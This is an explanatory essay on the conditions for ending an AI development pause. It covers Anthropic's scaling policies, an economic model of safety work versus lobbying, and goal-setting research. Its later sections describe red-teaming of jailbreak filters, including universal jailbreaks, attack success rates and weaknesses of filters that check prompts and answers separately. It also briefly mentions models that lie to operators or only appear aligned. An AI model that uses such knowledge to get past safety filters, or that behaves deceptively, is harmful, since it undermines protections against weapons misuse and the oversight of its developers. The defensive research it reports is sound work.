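# How achievable and aspirational conditions for resuming AI development shape behaviour

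## What an exit condition is, and what makes one achievable or aspirational

An AI pause is a halt in the development of AI models more capable than existing ones. A company may adopt one for itself, or governments may require one of every company. Most proposals cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and exclude narrow systems such as medical image classifiers. Unless its supporters want it to be permanent, a pause needs a rule for when it ends. The rule can be a date. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months. The rule can also be an exit condition, a requirement that developers must meet before resuming development.

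Advocates have argued far more about whether to pause than about how to end a pause. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander summarised a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, and listed when to lift a pause among their main disagreements. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that the mechanism for ending an agreement had still received little attention. An exit condition can be either what Finke calls a "relaxation condition", which raises the limit on development by a step, or a "termination condition", which ends the agreement for good.

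### How a threshold-triggered pause works

A treaty could start a pause on the day it comes into force, but a threshold-triggered pause begins only if a model reaches a capability threshold. This is a level of AI ability that requires stronger protections or a halt. Developers have written such thresholds into responsible scaling policies (RSPs), published documents that set out the safeguards a developer must have in place at each threshold.

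An early account of the idea is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, from September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted a policy to specify the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections that would contain them, and the tests that would detect them early. It also wanted a commitment to pause if protections lagged, and some way for outsiders to check. Its main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need filters and monitoring good enough to stop users from getting that help, and security good enough to prevent theft of the model. Without the filters and monitoring, it should not deploy the model, even internally. Without the security, it should pause building further models of that kind. The exit condition for that pause is sufficient security.

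Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in the same month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is the clearest version to study because it was the last one before the company gave up its unilateral commitment to pause in a February 2026 rewrite. Version 2.2 required full testing of a new model if it was notably more capable than the last fully tested one. Testers then had to show that the model fell well short of each threshold, or the company would treat it as having crossed that threshold. One threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

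A model over the line needed the next tier of safeguards. Anthropic called these tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered its ordinary models at the time, ASL-3 came next and is in force today, and the company never fully defined ASL-4 or anything above it. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on an isolated network. It expected these stopgaps to make harsher steps rare. The pause applied to new training. If a model still in training became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and had established that the standard was sufficient for the new model. This exit condition covered only security, not filters against misuse, so the company could resume training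 even if it could not yet deploy the model.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the company had met the standard, regardless of what competitors did. This is an individual exit, in which each developer resumes when it meets the condition itself. In a collective exit, all developers resume together once the condition holds. Because less careful rivals may carry on while a developer keeps an individual commitment, METR suggested an escape clause that lets a party relax its commitment if others do not make or keep a similar one. A developer that used the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

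### Safeguards and alignment

Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do. ASL-3 consists of two kinds: security against theft of the weights, and filters, monitoring and access rules against misuse. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Neither guarantees the other. A company could perfectly secure a model that lies to its operators, and a thief who stole a well-aligned model could retrain it for other purposes.

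In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This was a written argument that Anthropic had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and had reduced them to acceptable levels. The argument could draw on evidence of alignment, on monitoring, and on the limits of the model's capabilities. Under that wording, a developer might meet the requirement with a model whose alignment it doubted, if the monitoring was good enough. Showing that a risk is acceptable is less demanding than solving alignment, and an exit condition could require either.

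### The wording of real proposals

An exit condition is achievable if those it binds think they can meet it, with effort, within a period they can plan for. It is aspirational if nobody yet knows how to meet it, as with "alignment is solved".

The ASL-3 standard is the fullest example of an achievable condition. Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". For security, the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not state programmes that single out the company or roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic expected this work to occupy 5–10% of its employees. For deployment, expert testers had to show that attackers with realistic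 access were highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. Much of this still calls for judgement, but the requirements are specific enough for a security team to start work immediately.

Achievable conditions don't have to be about safeguards. One option in Alexander's survey is a "regulatory pause", which would last only until governments had set up an agency to vet frontier models.

PauseAI, on the other side, is a campaign group that wants a global halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a pause until there is "a broad consensus that we know how to develop frontier AIs safely", but later states that development should resume when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". These conditions differ, because experts could agree that a method is safe without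 having a proof, and a proof about one narrow property of a system might leave most of them unconvinced. In its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) would allow training models more powerful than GPT-4 only where developers can guarantee safety and there is strong democratic control. It accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case the ban should never end.

The Statement on Superintelligence concerns a more distant target, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from the Duke of Sussex to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The full text appears in a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories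 want a prohibition "not lifted before there is" a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and under control, as well as strong public support. The words "not lifted before" make these minimum requirements, so governments could keep the ban even if both were met.

Two further proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers regard loss of human control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a worldwide "Halt" on frontier AI that would last until the field has "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". They think this might take decades of research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,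 turned the idea into a draft treaty, with the United States and China at its head and a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. They leave the details of exit open, but suggest four conditions:

- a strong alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
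- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. The first two items make the list aspirational, since the third is largely safeguard work and the fourth is a difficult diplomatic task. The first also sets a minimum length for the halt, because even if a laboratory found a complete solution in the first month, building the required record would take years.

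Whether a condition counts as achievable depends on who is judging and when. A firm with thousands of employees may be able to plan for ASL-3 security where a start-up cannot. For alignment conditions, the judgement depends on a forecast of how hard alignment will be. In the debate that Alexander summarised, Nora Belrose argued that success at making language models behave suggested that alignment was going fairly well. Others replied that such training might only produce systems that say nice things to people with power over them while holding different goals. Someone who agrees with Belrose could see "solve alignment first" as a demanding target, but one that can be planned for. Scher and colleagues consider a similar objection, that AI systems could automate alignment research and make a short pause enough. They grant that this might work with far more caution than the field now shows,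 but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

Aspirational conditions could appear in companies' scaling policies as well as in campaigners' proposals. METR pointed out that sufficient protection against an AI able to cause human extinction might require major advances in basic science over a long and unpredictable time, and that an RSP might then commit its developer to an indefinite pause. Legislators in other fields have also deliberately set standards out of reach. They adopt technology-forcing rules, which are legal standards that existing technology cannot meet, to make industry invent technology that can.

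### Difficulty and precision

The difficulty of a condition is separate from its precision, though the debate often treats "achievable" as if it meant "concrete" and "aspirational" as if it meant "vague". Difficulty is how much work and discovery it takes to satisfy a condition. Precision is how far two honest judges, looking at the same facts, would agree on whether a developer has satisfied it. Easy and hard conditions both occur in precise and vague forms.

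| | Within reach | Very hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | ASL-3 security: protection from a listed set of attackers | Protection of model weights from theft by a state that targets the company |
| **Vague** | "Adequate safety measures" | "Justified confidence" that progress carries no catastrophic risk |

Protection from state-backed theft is a fairly definite target, since a government's own hackers could try to break in and report whether they succeeded. It also requires far more than ordinary corporate security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes security at roughly the fourth level of a scale by the research institute RAND among its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Finke suggests another precise and difficult condition, that a capable model produce no harmful output in a fixed test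 against motivated attackers. In the exercise behind that suggestion, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase "adequate safety measures" in Hardin's press release to describe what the Statement on Superintelligence asks for. He was not drafting a law, but if a legislature adopted the phrase as the exit condition, a developer could immediately claim to have met it, and a friendly regulator could agree. A strict regulator could use the same words to withhold approval forever. How hard a vague condition is to meet therefore depends largely on who judges it.

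Better drafting might help with a condition like "solve alignment first" if the problem is that nobody could tell when developers had done it, but it will not help if nobody knows how to do it. Finke also notes that a condition whose fulfilment is unambiguous tends to be a less accurate guide to whether the danger has passed, because research progress is hard to measure. A developer can then meet the letter of the requirement without achieving its purpose.

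In practice, conditions that are hard to meet also tend to be vague, because people can write a checklist only for work they roughly understand. Anthropic gave ASL-3 pages of criteria and left the content of ASL-4 to a future update. In version 3.4 of its policy, it asks for a "strong argument" that risk is low instead of setting out further levels, and admits that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. So when a company works hard towards a near target and neglects a distant one, the cause may be the distant target's difficulty, its vagueness, or both, and Anthropic's record alone is not enough to tell which.

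### Before a pause and during one

An exit condition can change behaviour even before a pause begins. Developers who see a threshold ahead may prepare for it so that they never have to stop. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began putting ASL-3 safeguards in place when its most recent model did not yet need them. A commitment or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off is called a forcing function.

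Developers may also avoid the trigger. In the debate that Alexander summarised, Belrose predicted that laboratories under a pause on large models would build smaller ones that used their parameters more efficiently. PauseAI tries to prevent this by covering any model that its developers expect to exceed GPT-4 in ability, whatever its size, but concedes that ability is hard to predict before training.

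Once a pause has begun, the same developers want it to end. They can do the required work, persuade the judges that they have done it, press for an easier condition, or leave the agreement. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into satisfying the condition "irrespective of the intent behind it", and warns that other parties may try to prolong a halt after development has become safe. The pressures differ from those before the pause, when a company weighs a delay that may never come and new models still bring in revenue. During the pause, every month costs the company money, and its researchers may also have less to work with, since much alignment research benefits from experiments on more advanced models.

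Almost all the evidence from AI concerns the period before a pause, because no developer has yet halted frontier training under an exit condition and resumed on meeting it. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 is direct evidence of how one company prepared for an achievable condition that it had written and would judge itself. It is only indirect evidence of how a company would behave during a pause. It is weaker still as evidence about a collective halt of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, in which no developer could resume on its own by meeting the condition first.

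## How the difficulty of a condition changes what developers spend money and effort on

A small economic model can illustrate how the incentives around an exit condition interact. Its numbers are arbitrary, and the developer in it cares only about profit. A company that also wanted safe AI for its own sake would do more safety work than the developer in the model.

### One developer with two ways out

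Suppose a developer gains V if its development resumes and nothing if it stays paused. It can spend x on meeting the exit condition, perhaps by hiring security engineers or alignment researchers, and y on getting the condition lifted, perhaps through lobbyists or lawsuits. Its chance of resuming is

1 − exp(−x/k − y/m)

where exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The numbers k and m measure how hard each route is. A developer that spends nothing has no chance of resuming. Every k units that it spends on the condition cut its remaining chance of failure to about 37% of what it was before, and every m units of lobbying do the same. An achievable condition has a low k and an aspirational one a high k.

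The developer chooses x and y to maximize its expected gain minus its spending. A unit spent on the condition adds 1/k to the sum x/k + y/m, and a unit spent on lobbying adds 1/m. If k is smaller than m, a unit adds more to the sum when spent on the condition, however much the developer has already spent. The developer therefore spends only on the easier route, and stops when one more unit would raise its expected gain by less than a unit. If c is the smaller of k and m, total spending is c × ln(V/c), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the chance of resuming is 1 − c/V. When c is larger than V, even the first unit costs more than it brings in, so the developer spends nothing.

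Here are the results for V = 1,000 and m = 100, with "safety work" meaning whatever the developer spends on meeting the condition.

| Situation | Safety work | Lobbying | Chance of resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable condition (k = 20) | about 78 | 0 | 98% |
| Aspirational condition (k = 400) | 0 | about 230 | 90% |
| Aspirational condition, lobbying cannot work | about 366 | 0 | 60% |
| Aspirational condition, lobbying cannot work, V = 300 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

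If the developer can lobby, it does no safety work under the aspirational condition and still has a 90% chance of resuming without having met it. If it cannot lobby, it does more than four times as much safety work under the aspirational condition as under the achievable one. People who want a pause to produce as much alignment research as possible could therefore reasonably prefer the aspirational condition, as long as they are confident that the rule will hold and that the prize is big enough.

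Spending depends heavily on the size of the prize, V. At V = 300, the aspirational condition draws no spending even with lobbying ruled out, while the achievable one still draws about 54 units. V could be that low for a company that has to wait for the payoff. A firm that discounts future profits at 13% a year values 1,000 units a decade from now at about 295 today, and conditions that need decades of research pay off even later. V is also lower before a pause than during one. If a developer sees a 30% chance that a pause will ever bind it, and must do the work in advance for it to count, a prize of 1,000 has an expected value of 300, so the developer would prepare for the achievable condition and ignore the aspirational one.

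### Where effort peaks

The aspirational condition in the table does well partly because k = 400 puts spending on safety almost at its peak. When lobbying cannot work and V is 1,000, this spending rises with k to a peak of about 368 units at k ≈ 368, then falls to zero at k = 1,000. With k = 800, the developer would spend about 179 units and have a one-in-five chance of resuming. Campaigners who want a condition that nobody knows how to meet may be asking for k = 800 or k = 5,000, and a developer cannot tell which from the word "aspirational".

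As k rises from 20 to the value where effort peaks, the developer works harder, but its chance of meeting the condition falls steadily from 98% to 63%. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wants targets to be "ambitious but achievable", and in this model the target that draws the most effort is one the developer would miss more than a third of the time.

If lobbying is a workable alternative to compliance, the developer stops doing safety work at a lower level of difficulty. With the difficulty of lobbying at m = 100, safety work rises to about 230 units as the difficulty of the condition, k, approaches 100, then drops to zero once k exceeds 100. A government could therefore tighten its condition several times, see more safety work each time, and lose all of it with one further step. It could restore the work without easing the condition by making lobbying harder than compliance, though not necessarily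 impossible. At k = 400, the developer returns to safety work once m is above 400.

The switch is sudden because the relative value of the two routes never changes in the formula. In practice, each route would give diminishing returns, since a company's first lobbyists would visit the friendliest legislators and its first safety researchers would take the most promising projects. The developer would then use both. For example, if √(x/k) and √(y/m) replace x/k and y/m, the developer divides its money between safety work and lobbying in the ratio m to k. With m = 100, five-sixths of its budget goes to safety work when k is 20, and one-fifth when k is 400. A harder condition still shifts money towards lobbying, but some safety work continues. A paused company that funds both an alignment team and a lobbying campaign would therefore be behaving much as this version implies, and the team's existence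 would be weak evidence of whether the condition was encouraging safety work or lobbying.

The model also assumes that the developer knows k, which no real company does for "solve alignment". Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that k is 20 for alignment and a 90% chance that alignment is impossible. If lobbying cannot work, it will spend about 32 units, roughly two-fifths of what it would spend if it were sure that k was 20. Two companies under the same aspirational condition could therefore behave quite differently if one agreed with Nora Belrose that alignment is going fairly well and the other agreed with her critics. The optimistic company would do more alignment research and would also be quicker to believe it had succeeded.

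### Free riding under a collective exit

Under a collective exit, each firm benefits from work that the others pay for. Suppose five firms each gain 1,000 if the pause ends, none of them can lobby, and k is 400. The chance of ending the pause now depends on their combined spending. A firm deciding whether to add one more unit counts only its own 1,000 and ignores the 4,000 that the other four would gain. It therefore stops contributing when the total reaches about 366 units, the same amount a single firm would spend alone.

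If the five firms acted as one company with a prize of 5,000, they would spend about 1,010 units, and their chance of resuming would rise from 60% to 92%. With costs shared equally, each firm would expect a net gain of about 718 units, compared with 527 when they decide separately. But the agreement would be fragile because each firm could gain by free-riding. If four firms paid their shares of about 202 units and the fifth paid nothing, the chance of resuming would still be about 87%, and the fifth firm could expect a net gain of 867 units.

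Free riding can also stop the work altogether. If each firm's prize is only 300, no firm finds it worthwhile to spend anything on the k = 400 condition. If the firms acted together for a joint prize of 1,500, they would spend about 529 units.

Individual exit removes this problem where the work is specific to each firm. If five firms each had to meet the k = 400 condition, each would spend about 366 units, for a total of about 1,830. This makes sense for security, because securing one company's servers doesn't protect another company's models. For alignment, much of the money would pay for the same discoveries five times. Firms could avoid this by publishing their results, but then each would again have a reason to wait for the others.

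Firms can free-ride on lobbying too, since a lifted ban helps every firm. With m = 100 and prizes of 1,000, five firms deciding separately would spend a total of about 230 units on lobbying, while five acting together would spend about 391. This is a problem for collective exit, because an industry organised well enough to share the cost of alignment research can just as easily share the cost of a campaign against the condition. If lobbying is the easier route, the firms will spend their joint money on the campaign.

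### Goals that people accept and goals that they reject

The model's rise and fall in effort comes from arithmetic about costs and prizes. Psychologists have spent decades testing how a goal's difficulty affects the people who pursue it, and their evidence for the rising part of the curve is strong. *New Directions in Goal-Setting Theory* (Locke and Latham, 2006) maintains that performance rises linearly with a goal's difficulty, as long as people are committed to the goal, are able to reach it, and have no conflicting goals. *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance* (Mento, Steel and Karren, 1987) pooled research from 1966 to 1984 and found strong support for the basic claim. It separated studies that compared hard goals with easy ones from studies that compared specific hard goals with vague instructions such as "do your best". The first comparison corresponds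 to an exit condition's difficulty and the second to its precision.

Locke and Latham's linear relationship between goal difficulty and performance holds only when people are able to reach the goal, are committed to it and have no conflicting goals. These provisos matter more for a pause than the relationship itself. An aspirational condition fails the ability proviso by definition. Commitment is doubtful when a government has imposed the condition on a company that never wanted to stop, and a company whose business is selling more capable models has a conflicting goal.

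Erez and Zidon (1984), in *Effect of Goal Acceptance on the Relationship of Goal Difficulty to Performance*, gave technicians and engineers a perceptual-speed task with increasingly hard goals, which the experiment led them to accept in one phase and reject in another. Performance improved with difficulty while participants accepted the goals and worsened with difficulty once they rejected them. This is the closest psychological finding to the model's peak, but a developer in the model cuts back because further spending no longer pays, whereas participants in the experiment did worse because they had stopped treating the goals as their own. If a company's leaders believed in an aspirational condition, the company could keep accepting it for some time, even at a difficulty where a developer in the model would give up.

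Difficulty alone doesn't always make people reject a goal. In *Study on setting goal difficulty for short non-recurring tasks to maximize performance*, Linde and Scholander (2006) expected that goals set too high would lower performance, but found that participants kept trying even when the goal was unattainable. The study was a student thesis about a short one-off exercise, so it deserves little weight, but it fits the idea that people will chase an impossible target when the attempt takes only a few minutes. Walking programmes show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Australia's exercise science association, describes a study by Anson and Madras in which people with difficult goals walked more than people with easy ones, even when they missed the target. According to the same statement, difficult goals can also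 bring stress and a sense of failure, and cause people to drop out.

People who face an impossible goal can also switch to another one. In one of the two experiments in *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, the researchers offered participants a different goal that served the same higher purpose, and recorded who quit, who switched and who carried on in vain. Switching corresponds to the developer that gives up on the condition and lobbies instead, because either route would let it resume. Carrying on in vain has no counterpart in the model, where the developer never knowingly wastes a unit. Real research organisations sometimes persist with projects that outsiders consider hopeless, and under an aspirational exit condition that persistence might be valuable if the outsiders turned out to be wrong.

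The effect of a difficult goal also depends on the type of work. Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989), in *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, found that goals did not raise productivity on certain complex tasks. One explanation is that a difficult target discourages people from experimenting with new methods. Linde and Scholander's survey of earlier research similarly suggests that as tasks become more complex, performance depends more on finding a good strategy and less on how high the goal is. Alignment research is much more like a search for a strategy than a speed test. Securing a data centre also takes problem-solving, but engineers already know many of the steps, so a hard, specific goal is more likely to have its usual benefit.

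### Pass/fail standards in schools

An exit condition is pass/fail, like a high-school diploma. Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, considers American students who are not going to university and whose future employers look only at whether they graduated. Each student weighs the extra pay from a diploma against the leisure lost to studying, and this sets the highest standard they are willing to meet. A student does just enough work to pass if the actual standard is within that limit, and no work if it is higher, because employers give no credit for coming close.

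Each student's effort therefore rises with the standard and then collapses. Effort still rises and then drops abruptly in a version that Costrell credits to Suk Kang, where luck partly determines who passes. The developer in the model above cuts back more gradually after the peak, because every unit it spends adds some chance of success. Whether real developers would cut back gradually or abruptly depends on how they see their chances. A firm that expects partial progress to count for nothing is closer to Costrell's student.

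Raising a standard makes people who can still meet it achieve more, but it makes others give up. Suppose that the most each student can achieve is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that students do just enough to meet the standard if they can and achieve nothing otherwise. A standard of 20 produces an average achievement of 16, because 80% of students meet it. A standard of 50 raises the average to 25, but a standard of 80 lowers it to 16 again because only a fifth of students still work. AI companies also differ in money and talent, so a tougher condition could draw more work from the richest firms while the weaker ones stopped trying. Society loses out when a student gives up, but a developer that gives up and obeys the pause builds no dangerous models, which supporters of a long pause might accept. They would still lose any safety research the developer would have done, and a firm that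 has stopped trying to meet the condition has a strong reason to look for another way to end or escape the pause.

Costrell also finds that when dropouts' earnings fall, students become willing to meet a higher standard, though each failure becomes more costly. V works the same way for a developer. The worse off a developer is while paused, the harder the condition it will try to meet, so a company that can support itself comfortably by selling its existing models will give up sooner than one that cannot.

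Free riding also appears among school districts. Most graduates look for jobs outside the district where they studied, and employers only partly distinguish one district's diploma from another's. A district that raises its standard therefore shares the benefit with graduates from elsewhere. Its own students aren't fully rewarded for the extra work, so more of them give up than would under a national standard. Costrell concludes that, for both reasons, identical districts acting separately set lower standards than a central authority would. Here the free riders set the standard, whereas in the five-firm example they have to meet it. The closer parallel for AI is countries that each write their own exit condition. A strict country would bear all the losses from its delay but share the added safety with everyone else, so each would be tempted to write an easier condition than a joint agreement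 would contain.

Costrell's paper is theoretical, and the evidence it mentions is mixed. He cites a 1992 study by Jonathan Jacobson of American states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation. Students in the bottom fifth improved, while those in the middle three-fifths got worse. Costrell considers the improvement somewhat relevant to his model, but the decline was concentrated among students heading for university, whom the model leaves out. Because the tests set a minimum, the results provide little evidence about standards that hardly anyone can meet.

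A stricter rule can raise the failure rate even if people try just as hard. Betts and Costrell distinguish sorting, in which the rule only divides students differently, from adverse incentive effects, in which students respond by working less. Similarly, if few developers met a demanding condition for ending a pause, an observer would need to look at what they spent and what research they did before concluding that the condition had discouraged them.

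### From people to firms

Costrell's argument transfers to companies more easily than the psychology does, because it needs only someone who compares what passing requires with the reward, and a board of directors arguably does this better than a teenager. The results of the goal-setting experiments depend on commitment and discouragement, which are states of mind, whereas a company can raise its budget for a target even if half its staff think the target is absurd. A company can also increase its ability by hiring people with skills it lacks. Hiring experienced security engineers, for example, makes an achievable condition easier still, but money helps less when nobody has the missing knowledge.

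Participants in these experiments also could not lobby the experimenter. A volunteer who disliked the goal could ignore it or leave but could not get it replaced, and Costrell's students must likewise take the standard as given. The research therefore tests something like the version of the model in which lobbying cannot work. It supports the idea that effort rises with difficulty and may later fall, but it does not test the switch from safety work to lobbying, which is the main reason the aspirational condition looks bad in the table. The relevant evidence on that switch comes from industries that have faced costly rules and tried to change them.

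Laboratory exercises also differ from a pause in duration, since an exercise may last minutes and a pause could go on for years. Linde and Scholander cite research suggesting that people cannot keep up their maximum effort for long. A company can rotate its staff, but its investors may also tire.

The experiments apply most directly to the researchers at a paused company. Management sets the alignment budget, but the researchers decide how hard to think about the problem and whether to stay. Many of them want to solve it whatever the exit condition is, so they may accept a goal that their employer privately considers unreachable. An aspirational condition could then produce good work from a small team with a small budget.

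## Achievable safeguard targets as a spur to security and evaluation work

The main argument for achievable conditions is that a public target can get everyone at an AI company working on the same safeguard. Security engineers, product managers, salespeople and researchers answer to different bosses, and on a typical day most of them have more pressing work than protecting a model from theft or from misuse by would-be bioweapon makers.

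### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that publicly names a safeguard and then fails to deliver it suffers embarrassment or a direct cost, such as a delayed launch.
2. The safeguard is within reach, so the company can avoid this by doing the work.
3. The work needs many teams, which would otherwise put their own priorities first.
4. Therefore, a public target gets the work done sooner or better than good intentions would.

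The conclusion depends on all three premises. Busy teams will ignore a target if missing it has no consequences. If the target can't be met, the company may do better to dispute or drop it. And if one team could do the work alone, a manager could assign it, and a public promise would add little.

The idea that achievable targets encourage work on safeguards dates back to the first responsible scaling policies. In 2023 METR argued that such a policy would oblige a developer to get its protections working before it scaled past a dangerous point. It also expected that writing a policy would show developers which protections to work on first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom METR credited with much of the policies' design, argued the same year that even preliminary policies, such as Anthropic's, reduced risk. He thought they made work on key protections more urgent, and made a pause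 more likely if those protections were not ready in time.

In these early statements, the main penalty for failure was a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, puts more weight on embarrassment. He says most of the pressure inside Anthropic came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone whose decision endangered that goal could expect objections.

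A company that has already paused needs this kind of pressure less, because the delay is a stronger incentive than embarrassment and launches take up less of its engineers' time. The argument therefore applies mostly to the period before a pause.

### What ASL-3 asked for

The best-documented case is Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. Anthropic activated it when releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it had not established that the model needed it. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold for requiring the standard. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch, find stopgaps, or make a safety case it did not think it could make.

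For deployment, ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous abilities. The company had to map the likely threats, build several layers of defence, and have experts attack them (red-teaming). It also had to fix weaknesses quickly, monitor the system, set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted model, and ensure equivalent protection when other companies hosted its models.

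Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted "robust". The company committed to placing significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, but set no numerical target because nobody could reliably quantify the risk. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly. It focused on universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most questions in a field. The company reasoned that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would not be enough.

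When Anthropic made this commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and preventing that was an unsolved technical problem. Karnofsky says only that the goal turned out to be achievable. ASL-3 is therefore an imperfect test of the argument, since people call the target achievable partly because Anthropic achieved it. If the research had failed, they might now call the same target aspirational.

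### From a written standard to working filters

The effort's main product was Constitutional Classifiers, filters that monitor conversations and block help with weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers* that they did the work as part of Anthropic's scaling-policy commitments. Karnofsky likewise says that researchers prioritized it largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist jailbreaks.

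The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, it might allow questions about the properties of household chemicals and forbid questions about acquiring restricted ones. The researchers had a language model write example conversations on both sides of the line, then varied them by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They used the results to train two filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model produces it and stops the answer if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

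Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of real requests.

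Anthropic also challenged the public to get past filters against chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warned that the filters it deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be weaker.

The company expected people to keep finding holes, and planned to close them quickly. In one test, researchers took past attacks, generated variations on the earlier half and retrained a filter on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took under an hour and checking it took one or two more, though deployment could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at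 most one day in every five to ten. That is still many days for a defence against mass-casualty weapons to be vulnerable, but far fewer than if such jailbreaks were always easy to find.

### Getting the whole company to run them

A research team can invent a filter largely on its own, but it needs the rest of the company's help to put one on every relevant conversation. Karnofsky describes this work at Anthropic. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap, and update those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose legitimate requests the filters blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters under the same rules.

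Many of the people involved were busy, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky argues that without a common goal, only some of them would have made the filters a priority, and protection would have been weak because a single gap can undo everyone else's work. The policy gave them that goal. It also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer grounds to take part in decisions across the company and to meet regularly with the departments concerned.

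Karnofsky, who worked on the written report on the safeguards, says that gathering the information in one place showed the company where its defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This pressure requires only a promise to keep publishing, so it could also work for an exit condition if developers had to report regularly on their progress towards meeting it.

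Karnofsky is less sure that the goal was worth so much effort. He presents the case as proof that a policy can get a company to carry out a large project, but leaves open whether this was the best project.

### Cheaper filters and better attacks

Sharma and colleagues considered their filters practical to deploy. A year later, a team that included several of the same researchers wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the costs had limited deployment. They also reported new ways around the original filters, which checked prompts and answers separately and could miss harm that was visible only when the two were read together.

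They replaced the pair with an "exchange" filter that checks each answer alongside its prompt. This made the system harder to beat but required about 50% more compute. They then had a small filter screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger filter. For the final version they added probes, simple classifiers that check the main model's existing calculations for signs of harmful content, so they need almost no extra compute.

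In the table below, a serious attack is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Cost of filters (original = 1) | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of filters | 1 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 |
| Exchange filter | 1.5 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage screening | about 0.3 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 |
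| Two stages with probes | under 0.04 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 |

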